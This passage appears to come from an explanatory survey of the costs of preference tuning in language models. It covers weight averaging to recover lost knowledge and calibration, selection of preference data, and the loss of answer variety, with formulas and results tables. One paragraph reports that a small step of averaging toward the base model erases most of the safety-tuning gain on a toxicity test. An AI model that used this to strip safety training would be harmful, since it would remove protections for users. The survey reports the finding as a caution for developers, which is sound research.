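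A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, but the theory makes a prediction that the team could test. The lower layers of a network, which process the input first, tend to handle basic features such as the representation of words. Chat and translation both need those features, so averaging the lower layers should help both. The team divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the tuned weights in the other two. Averaging the lowest block raised both the reward and the scores on older skills. The same happened in models tuned with PPO and DPO. I find this more convincing than the proof, since merely undoing some of the tuning would have lowered the reward.

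### A different ratio for each block

The next version, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each block its own ratio. With three blocks, developers search for the values of a₁, a₂ and a₃ that give the highest reward. The mean of the three must equal a fixed a, which keeps the overall distance from the old model about the same.

Searching directly for the best ratios would mean running reinforcement learning again. Lin and colleagues instead had the tuned model answer the training prompts, kept about 2,000 answers with high rewards, and adjusted the ratios to make those answers as probable as possible. This procedure needs no examples of the skills it is supposed to protect, which is useful because nobody can list everything a model learned in pretraining. When the team used another method to fit 26 separate ratios to reading-comprehension data, that method preserved common sense poorly.

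For all three tuning methods, separate ratios gave a better trade-off than a single one. Increasing the number of blocks to six or nine raised the reward a little further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because having more ratios to adjust made it easier to overfit to the reward.

The team checked the result on a larger model, Zephyr-7B-β, which other developers had made by applying DPO to a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Averaging raised Zephyr's win rate against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%. It also raised the model's reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2 and its common-sense score by 0.2 points. A second Zephyr model, built on Google's Gemma, improved on the same four measures by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

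All eight changes were improvements, but small ones. The comparison also leaves out the scores from before DPO, so it doesn't show what share of the lost ability averaging restored. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate the alignment tax.

They used a = 0.2 for the Zephyr test and recommend it in general. Taken literally, their formula then puts 80% of the weight on the version before tuning. It would be surprising if such a model lost no reward, so they may have reversed the weights in the experiments, with only 20% on the version before tuning. Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to try several values when using the method.

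### Calibration plots and a measure of error

Lin and colleagues measured only accuracy and similar scores. Tuning can leave those unchanged and still make a model's confidence less reliable, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. On a subset of MMLU, a test with four options per question, OpenAI recorded the probability the model gave each option. It then grouped the options by probability and checked how often those in each group were correct. If a model is perfectly calibrated, options given a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. The pretrained model came close to this standard. After post-training, its calibration was significantly worse, although its average accuracy on exams had barely changed.

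Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns such a plot into one number. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 90% confident and gets 45 right, which is 75%, so the gap is 0.15. On the other 40 it is 60% confident and gets 22 right, or 55%, for a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Zero is perfect, but a low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that gets 30% of questions right and reports 30% confidence on every one has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

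### Why pretraining calibrates and preference tuning doesn't

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes why base models are calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer to a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would make the model better at predicting text. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so it should remove any error of this sort that the model can easily learn to correct. This explanation assumes that the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. It therefore predicts worse calibration when a model reasons at length first, which is what the researchers found, even in base models.

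Preference tuning has a different objective. Suppose that, on some type of question, the base model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 0.2 higher than the alternatives, and β is 0.1, the ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. The model then gives that answer about 95% of the time, but it is still right only 70% of the time. The model can therefore become far too confident without forgetting anything.

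Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on the meaning of answers rather than single tokens. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while tuned models generally weren't. In one family of models built on Mistral-7B, the version tuned with DPO was poorly calibrated, and both the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning did better. Most of the loss of calibration in that family seems to come from preference tuning.

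### Averages that beat both parents

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) applied averaging to calibration in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They mixed pretrained models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with their official instruction-tuned versions, varying the proportions in steps of a tenth. "Tuned" here covers everything the developers did after pretraining, so the differences aren't the effect of preference tuning alone.

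The table gives accuracy in percent and ECE on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The middle column of each group is for a = 0.5. The Llama average follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. This choice made little difference in the other models.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, a = 0.5 | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, a = 0.5 | ECE, tuned |
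|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 44.0 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 51.6 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 29.0 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 | 36.4 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7 | 36.5 | 37.7 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

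Tuning changed accuracy by at most 5 points, raising it in some models and lowering it in others, but it made calibration worse in all of them because it inflated their confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

The halfway average was more accurate than both the base and tuned versions for every model except Llama, six of the seven. The table uses the same ratio throughout because choosing the best of nine averages by their test scores would exaggerate the benefit. With the best ratio for each model, Hu and colleagues report that the two largest Gemma models gained more than 4 points over their tuned versions, but closer to 2 points over their base versions. The halfway average also removed around half of the calibration error that tuning had added in the Gemma models,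 and more than half in the others.

Temperature scaling, a simpler correction for overconfidence, flattens a model's probabilities by a constant amount, which developers need labeled answers to choose. It can lower ECE, but it can't improve accuracy because it doesn't change which option ranks first. Averaging improved accuracy, so it does more than flatten the probabilities. It also helped on SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups of people give to surveys and experiments. The base model scored 7.7, the tuned model 18.2 and the best averaged model 20.4.

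Hu and colleagues explain these results by the shape of the training loss. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense, but a tuned model starts from the base model's weights, and the path between the two tends not to cross any region where the model works badly. They suggest that tuning pushes the model into a narrow region of overconfident solutions, and that averaging moves it back toward a broader one. They say they have no formal theory of why a point in between should beat both ends. Setting a above 1, which moves the weights past the tuned model, was destructive. At a = 2, Gemma 3 12B scored 11.6% on MMLU-Pro, close to random guessing.

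### What averaging gives up

The halfway averages lose much of the improvement that tuning was meant to bring. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, Gemma 3 12B scored 19% before tuning, 77% after and 46% halfway. On the hardest MATH problems, it scored 16%, 56% and 43%. Weighting the average toward the tuned model is a better compromise. With a = 0.8, the averaged Gemma 3 27B scored 3 points lower than the tuned model on IFEval and 1 point lower on MATH, but almost 3 points higher on MMLU-Pro, and its calibration error was about a third lower.

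Safety training is far more fragile. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher scores are safer, Gemma 3 12B scored 43.2 before tuning and 86.4 after it. Moving the weights a tenth of the way back to the base model cut the score to 58.2, erasing about two-thirds of the improvement. The same step erased all of Qwen2.5 7B's improvement. Every Qwen average scored 1 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen, which doesn't quite fit Hu and colleagues' claim that no average was less safe than the already public base model. A developer who averaged weights to repair calibration would need to test safety again and probably retrain for it.

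Averaging may not reliably preserve knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that merging models did not yet reliably reduce forgetting. It measured forgetting by counting the individual questions that a model got right before a training stage and wrong after it, correcting for guessing. Without the correction, a model that guessed among four options both times would seem to forget 19% of the questions. The study also found that later training doesn't automatically erode knowledge from pretraining, and that the amount of forgetting depends on the method and the scale.

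Hu and colleagues' results can also be right. An average score rises whenever a model gains more correct answers than it loses, so a merged model could outscore both models it was made from and still miss some questions the base model answered correctly. For someone who cares about particular facts, the question-by-question count is more useful than the average.

### Which preference pairs cause the forgetting

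Averaging repairs a model after the damage. In August 2026, Kim and colleagues published a way to avoid some of the damage by choosing the training data. They began with the size and direction of the push that each preference pair gives the weights under DPO. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the push is proportional to

σ(−βm) × [ direction that makes A more likely − direction that makes B more likely ],

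where m is how far training has already widened the gap between the two answers, compared with the base model. At the start, m is zero for every pair, so every pair gets the same weight of one half. That includes pairs that the model already ranks correctly. DPO pushes on those as hard as on the rest, which moves the weights without teaching the model much.

Kim and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the base model already favored one answer, using the difference in average log-probability per token. Pairs where it strongly favors the preferred answer are mostly redundant, while pairs where it strongly favors the rejected answer require a large change to overturn something deeply learned. Both kinds should cause more forgetting than pairs where the model favors neither answer strongly.

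They tested this by sorting Anthropic's preference data into five equal groups and tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each group separately. The tax was 3.48 points in the most lopsided group and below one point in the other four. The most lopsided group also produced the smallest improvement in agreement with human preferences.

The difference in length between the two answers also matters. The gap m is a sum over tokens, so a long answer can dominate it. If tuning raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, m grows by 2 when the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, even though the model has learned nothing about quality. The tax was 0.38 points for the fifth of pairs with the most similar lengths and 2.19 for the fifth with the most different, though it didn't rise evenly in between.

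The last feature is how much vocabulary a pair shares with general test material such as exam and math questions. Kim and colleagues argued that similar text would produce conflicting updates. Their results only partly support this. The model learned less about preferences from the most similar pairs, gaining 1.67 points compared with 3.80 from the least similar, but it didn't forget more.

BALIGN, the paper's selection rule, scales each of the three measures from 0 to 1, adds them with adjustable weights, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. That leaves a little over 2,000 pairs from each of two datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The table compares this selection with the full data and with a random 5%. The tax is the average loss in points across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, code and math. The gain is the increase in the share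 of held-out pairs where the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

| Model and data | Full data: tax | Full data: gain | Random 5%: tax | Random 5%: gain | BALIGN 5%: tax | BALIGN 5%: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 | 3.33 | 1.13 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.93 | 10.82 |
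| Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 | 8.06 | 0.70 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 8.37 |

The random sample is the fair comparison for BALIGN, because training on less data reduces forgetting whatever the data is. In every row, cutting the full data to a random 5% accounts for more than half of the reduction in tax. For Llama on harmlessness, BALIGN's tax is barely lower than the random sample's, and its advantage is almost entirely its larger gain.

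Selective DPO, a rival method that keeps the pairs easiest for a DPO model to learn, gives better evidence that the choice of pairs matters. It also used 5% of the helpfulness data on Llama, but its tax was 5.18 points, almost as high as with the full data and six times BALIGN's. It taught the preferences better, though, with a gain of 5.64 points. Easy pairs may often be ones the model already ranks correctly, which would fit Kim and colleagues' account.

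BALIGN uses samples of the general tests to compute similarity and choose its settings, so developers have to decide in advance which skills to protect. Lin and colleagues' method avoids this weakness. BALIGN's gain also measures only how well the model ranks existing answers, which may not mean that it writes better ones.

### Erased or suppressed

The average includes the weights from before tuning, so recovery alone is weak evidence that an ability survived the tuning. The speed of recovery is more informative.

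Gemma 3 12B lost 2.5 points on MMLU-Pro after tuning, and moving its weights a tenth of the way back to the base model recovered 1.5 of them. The same step recovered slightly more than the full 1.6-point loss in the 27-billion-parameter model, and slightly more than the full loss for Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA. If the damage had built up evenly between the base model and the tuned one, this step should have recovered only about a tenth of it. Most of the knowledge was probably still in the tuned weights, and the last part of the weight change was interfering with its use. The results don't prove this, because that last part could also have caused most of the actual loss of knowledge.

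Calibration followed a different pattern in Gemma 3 12B. Moving the weights a tenth of the way back to the base model removed 20% of the added calibration error, and moving them halfway removed 52%, so the recovery was more nearly proportional to the share of old weights. This would be expected if tuning had replaced the base model's uncertainty estimates and averaging put some of them back. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, moving a tenth of the way back removed nearly all of the added error, so even for calibration the pattern may depend on how the developer tuned the model.

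## Loss of variety in the answers of tuned language models

A tuned model can keep its exam scores and still give everyone who asks the same question much the same answer. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the best-known complaint, that ChatGPT seems to tell only a handful of jokes. Researchers who measure variety must decide what counts as a difference between two answers, and their results depend heavily on that decision.

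### Better summaries that are more alike

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained two versions of LLaMA 7B, an early open model, to summarize Reddit posts. The first was trained only to imitate human summaries. The second started from the first and went through RLHF, with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons, so the difference between the two comes from RLHF alone.

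The team generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured variety in three ways. The first counted distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions and have a cosine similarity near 1, while those of unrelated texts score near 0. The third counted how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other.

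RLHF made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning, but made no clear difference to how often they contradicted each other. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the tuned model leaned toward one style whatever the input.

The same tuning improved the model's summaries, as judged by GPT-4. It preferred the RLHF version on both Reddit posts and news articles, although neither version had been trained on news articles. In a separate test of instruction-following models, RLHF had its clearest advantage on instructions with several steps, which were least like the training data. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety in those models, though they suspected that their measures didn't work well on long answers. Their evidence for a trade-off between generalization and variety therefore comes from short summaries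 by a small model from 2023.

### Random numbers, hiding places and poems

Whether lost variety matters depends on the task, so *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) uses tasks that a predictable model does badly. It compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three came from the Tulu 3 project and were taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

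In the first experiment, researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly. The tuned models strongly favored 7, as people do, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models' most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

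Asking for ten numbers at once made the overall counts of each number more even, but it didn't make the tuned models random. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. Every tuned model most often produced no repeats, while the base models most often produced three.

The researchers then had the models play two games against a program that could see the probability they gave each move. In rock paper scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

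| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

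The base model did best in every column, but preference tuning caused only part of the loss. In hide and seek, supervised fine-tuning lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 45 points, and DPO lowered it by another 36. In rock paper scissors, DPO accounted for about two-thirds of the combined loss. Many people never use a base model, so they see the effect of both stages together.

The poetry test is closer to ordinary use than the random-number and game tests. West and Potts took five four-line poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter models on each of four topics, and paid people to compare them in pairs. Some people judged originality, some pleasantness and some which poem they preferred. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics and for pleasantness on none. A base-model poem also won for preference on one topic, although the base model's poems had the lowest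 median rank. With four topics and 15 poems per contest, this evidence is only suggestive.

### The same answer from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 queries that allow many good answers, all taken from real chatbot conversations, and used 100 of them to study how much models repeat themselves. They drew 50 answers to each query from each model and calculated the average similarity between the answers' embeddings. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and query.

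Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarity scores from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned the same sentence. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their descriptions of a phone case. If models are this similar, switching between them may do little to help someone who wants new ideas.

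These figures can't show how much of the similarity came from preference tuning, because Jiang and colleagues compared finished models with each other and not with their base versions. They suggest that the overlap between different companies' models may come from shared training data or from training on text that other models wrote.

A similarity of 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Randomly paired answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same query share a topic and a format even when their ideas have nothing in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Neither team collected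 answers from people for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also give similar answers.

The original paper used that request as its main illustration, with a plot of answers from 25 models that shows two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 750 answers from 15 newer models by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in only 13.6%. Rarer comparisons included glaciers and candles. In a set of answers that the original team shared, rivers made up 90.2% and weaving only 3.3%. The river dominated even more than the two clusters suggest, but other comparisons still appeared. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

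### Ten answers to one question

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, drawing ten answers per question from each version and grouping similar answers. All ten answers fell into a single group for 28.5% of questions with the tuned model, compared with 1.0% with the base model. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 with the base model to 3.58 with the tuned model.

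The paper calls the groups semantic clusters, but it sorts answers by spelling. Two answers belong together if they share enough pairs of adjacent characters, and a chain of such matches can join answers that don't match directly. When Liu instead used language models to check whether two answers imply each other, all ten answers counted as equivalent for only 6% to 9% of the questions. On the full benchmark of 790 questions, the rate was 40% by shared characters and 79% by embeddings. The gap between 28.5% and 1.0% is far too large to be chance, but the 28.5% figure depends on how answers are grouped.

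Length matters as well. The main test cut answers off at 40 tokens, which leaves little room to differ. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the tuned model's rate from 32% to 8%. (The abstract gives 33.5% for 200 tokens on 200 questions, so the size of this effect is unclear.)

Other tuned models lost much less variety. The rate was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B, the same as for Qwen's base model. Liu also followed two families through their training stages and concluded that DPO, not supervised fine-tuning, causes the collapse, but the evidence is thin. In the first family, which ends in Zephyr, the rate rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO, or from zero questions to three and then eight. The average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 to 8.01. In the second family, Tulu 3, it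 fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning.

### Why the ideal solution concentrates on one answer

Some of this loss follows from the objective itself. The ideal result of RLHF with a KL penalty gives each answer its base probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant. Taking the ratio of two answers A and B to the same prompt removes the constant:

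p⋆(A) / p⋆(B) = [ p₀(A) / p₀(B) ] × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards, so a small difference in reward can make one answer far more probable than the other. Suppose the base model gives four answers with equal probability, and one earns a reward of 1.0 while the other three earn 0.9.

| Penalty β | Best answer | Each of the other three | Average reward |
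|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 25% | 25% | 0.925 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 24.4% | 0.927 |
| 0.05 | 71.1% | 9.6% | 0.971 |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 0.005% | 1.000 |

With β = 0.05, the gap of 0.1 makes the best answer e², or 7.4, times as likely as each of the other three, so it gets 7.4 / (7.4 + 3) = 71% of the probability. With β = 0.01, the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and the other three answers together get about 0.01%. The average reward rises by less than 0.08. If the reward model's gap of 0.1 was an error, the tuned model has lost three good answers without getting any better.

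Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β values are hard to compare between projects that use different reward models.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to argue that collapse results from the training objective rather than from a failure to optimize it. They show that each update under the standard objective moves the model toward the distribution p⋆. If p⋆ has one narrow peak, better optimization only gets the model there sooner. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally likely before tuning.

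*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a sound proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that any answer the base model could give keeps some probability above zero under the formula. This guarantee has little practical value, because the bottom row of the table also meets that condition, and a user would still have to ask thousands of times to see one of the other three answers.

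The formula predicts that a stronger KL penalty will preserve more variety, but when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the variety among summaries of the same post fell. Summary quality also fell, as expected. They left the reason for the loss of variety to future research. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, so the formula may poorly predict what a moderate change in β does before that point.

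### When every good answer earns the same reward

Equal rewards do not solve the problem. An automatic check in mathematics or programming, for example, often gives every correct answer the same reward. The exponential then equals 1 for any two correct answers, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. If the base model gave one correct method 99 times as often as another, the ideal tuned model does too, whatever the strength of the penalty β.

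GX-Chen and colleagues tested for this loss of variety by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalties and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model had favored.

The formula's target doesn't account for the whole collapse, even in an experiment designed to illustrate its effect. Equal rewards should preserve the base model's preference, not strengthen it, and a run that settled on 2 moved against that preference. Chance probably plays a part. If one number happens to appear more often among the rewarded samples early on, training makes it more likely, and it then appears more often still.

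### Changing the rewards to keep several answers

If the target is the problem, developers can specify another one. GX-Chen and colleagues first choose a threshold for a good enough answer. Among the answers above it, they take the one that the base model finds most likely and call it the anchor, z. They then replace the reward of every other good answer y with

r(z) + β · [ log p₀(z) − log p₀(y) ].

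The rarer an answer was in the base model, the larger its bonus. Putting the new reward into the formula for p⋆ cancels the factor p₀(y) and leaves p₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β) for every good answer, so these answers all become equally likely. Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards.

Suppose two correct answers both earn 1.0, and the base model gives the first nine times as often as the second. With β = 0.05, the second answer's reward rises by 0.05 × log 9, or 0.11. This small bonus lowers the ideal ratio from 9:1 to 1:1. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with this change learned to give the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

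The results on ordinary chat requests are less striking. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and counted how many clearly different kinds of answer it gave to a prompt. The count was 4.01 before tuning, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after another standard method. These differences are well within the margin of error, so by this measure there was hardly any collapse to repair. The adjusted rewards gave a count of 4.14, or 4.62 with a different form of penalty, and also the highest scores from a second reward model that wasn't used in training. But variety measured by embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 with every method, including the adjusted rewards.

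The adjustment has drawbacks of its own. It treats all answers above the threshold as equally good, so it discards the reward model's information about which is best. It also evens out the probabilities of exact strings, so a hundred rewordings of one idea count as a hundred answers.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting that effect. Its remedy divides an outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it, so that common outcomes receive less reward. This is meant to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. In the example with four answers, the best answer would then have a probability of 27% and each of the others 24%, with no KL penalty to adjust.

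### Annotators who like familiar text

The formula explains how tuning magnifies a difference in reward, but not why familiar answers so often have the higher reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this to the annotators who compare the outputs. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to take in. If annotators choose the more typical of two equally good answers, a reward model learns to score typical text higher. *Verbalized Sampling* calls this tendency typicality bias and reports finding it in preference datasets.

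The bias is easy to add to the formula. Let an answer's reward be its true quality q plus a bonus α · log p₀(y), where the base model's own probability stands in for how typical the text is. The ideal solution becomes proportional to

p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q/β).

When two answers have the same quality, only the first factor affects their relative probability. Without the bias, the exponent is 1 and tuning preserves the base model's ratio, but the bias raises the exponent and increases the ratio. Suppose the base model splits 60 to 40 between two equally good answers and α is 0.1. With β = 0.05, the exponent is 3 and the split becomes 77 to 23. With β = 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the more typical answer gets almost 99%.

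The two explanations are therefore complementary. Annotators slightly prefer the typical answer, and the objective amplifies that preference until the model gives the typical answer almost every time. This would also explain West and Potts' random-number results, in which 7 was the most common choice by a small margin before tuning and by a large one afterward.

Their poetry contests give some independent support. A poem's preference rank correlated modestly with its rank for pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with its rank for originality (−0.08), so training a model on these preferences would not reward originality. Still, neither the bias nor the KL formula explains the variety that Llama 3.1 lost in supervised fine-tuning, which came before any training on comparisons between answers.

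### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy of the same name that needs no training. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities and picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A model asked for one joke tends to give its most typical joke. A typical reply to a request for five is a list of different jokes, so the same tendency toward typical replies produces variety.

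According to Liu's summary, DPO cut one measure of variety from 20.8% to 10.8%, and the prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. DPO had therefore suppressed that part of the variety without erasing it. Schaeffer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the metaphors about time, because the unusual comparisons already appeared under the ordinary prompt and changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety.

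The probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers at once, on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, the plain request covered 92.4% of the possibilities for Llama 8B and 92.8% for GPT-4o, compared with 89.3% and 77.6% for the original verbalized prompt. Most of the benefit may come from having the earlier answers in the model's context.

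Prompting helps only the people who know to do it, so Jiang and colleagues argue for fixing training as well. They had tried min-p sampling, a way of drawing tokens meant to increase variety, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Diverse Preference Optimization, which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the training pairs instead. In Liu's description, it trains the model to prefer rare but high-quality answers. Suppose a model writes eight openings for a story. Six are good and begin with a storm, one is good and begins at the dentist, and one makes no sense. Ordinary selection takes the highest-scoring opening as the preferred answer, probably one of the storms, while the new rule takes the one at the dentist. The loss function can stay the same as in DPO, but the pairs now discourage typical answers.

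This works only if the reward model can distinguish good but unusual answers from merely strange ones. Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 human judgments for each of many answers, give reason to doubt that it can. They found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even when the answers were about equally good overall. Variety is most useful in those cases. Liu leaves testing models trained this way on the single-group measure to future work.

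### Whether the lost answers were bad ones

A model can become less varied by making fewer mistakes, which should not count as a loss of ability. This surely explains some of the measured drop in variety. If a base model gives ten answers to a TruthfulQA question that differ in more than wording, several of them must be wrong. Liu gives an example in which all ten answers fell into a single group. The question was what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and every answer explained that the seeds pass through harmlessly. Adding an answer that disagreed would not be an improvement.

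But dropping bad answers can't explain all of the lost variety. In the test with 1 and 2, both answers were correct by definition, and training still eliminated one of them. The same goes for random numbers, since 4 is as good an answer as 7.

Kirk and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They had the supervised model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, which discards low-scoring summaries without changing any weights. GPT-4 judged the selected summaries better than the RLHF model's, yet across different posts they were about as varied as the supervised model's unfiltered summaries, or more so. Filtering for quality therefore didn't produce the sameness across posts that RLHF did. The comparison doesn't cover repeated summaries of a single post, where RLHF reduced variety the most.

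In creative writing, the objection depends on who decides what is bad. Annotators ranked the base model's poems low on preference but ranked its best ones first on originality. A company that wants satisfied customers could reasonably call the tuned poems an improvement, but a poet looking for an unexpected line would be worse off with the tuned model.

A fair test would count the different good answers a model gives in a fixed number of attempts. By that standard, tuning can help even as overall variety falls. For example, a tuned model that gives four different answers, all of them good, is a more useful source of ideas than a base model that gives ten different answers, only two of them good.

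### Tasks that depend on variety

A tuned model that has lost variety can succeed more often than its base model on a single attempt at a problem but less often over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and a tuned model always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt at each, the tuned model solves 50% on average and the base model 30%. With ten attempts, the base model solves each problem at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, while the tuned model is still at 50%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern as frequent when developers train on automatically checked answers. But DPO raised Olmo 3's success over several attempts at competition mathematics, so tuning doesn't always have this effect.

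Chemists working on drug discovery also want many different candidate molecules, because most will fail later. GX-Chen and colleagues applied their adjusted rewards to a model that writes chemical formulas. In the stricter setting of one task, the number of unique high-scoring molecules rose from 1,098 to 1,235 with the same number of evaluations. On a broader measure of how different the molecules were, the two methods tied.

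Variety also helps people detect errors. One common check is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. If a tuned model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the check misses the error. Liu found that on the TruthfulQA questions where all ten answers fell into one group, the check did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model's token probabilities did slightly better, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This problem differs from the calibration error that weight averaging reduced, although both can come from the same concentration of probability.

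Most people who ask a factual question want the one right answer every time. The loss of variety matters more when many people use the same model for ideas, or when one person asks again because the first answer wasn't what they wanted.

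## Reasoning models after safety tuning

Safety tuning trains a model to decline harmful requests, a different preference from those covered so far. This matters most for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. After safety tuning, such a model might score lower on a math test because it refuses some of the questions, because it has learned to reason briefly, or because it has forgotten some math. In the first two cases, it still has the ability to solve the problems.

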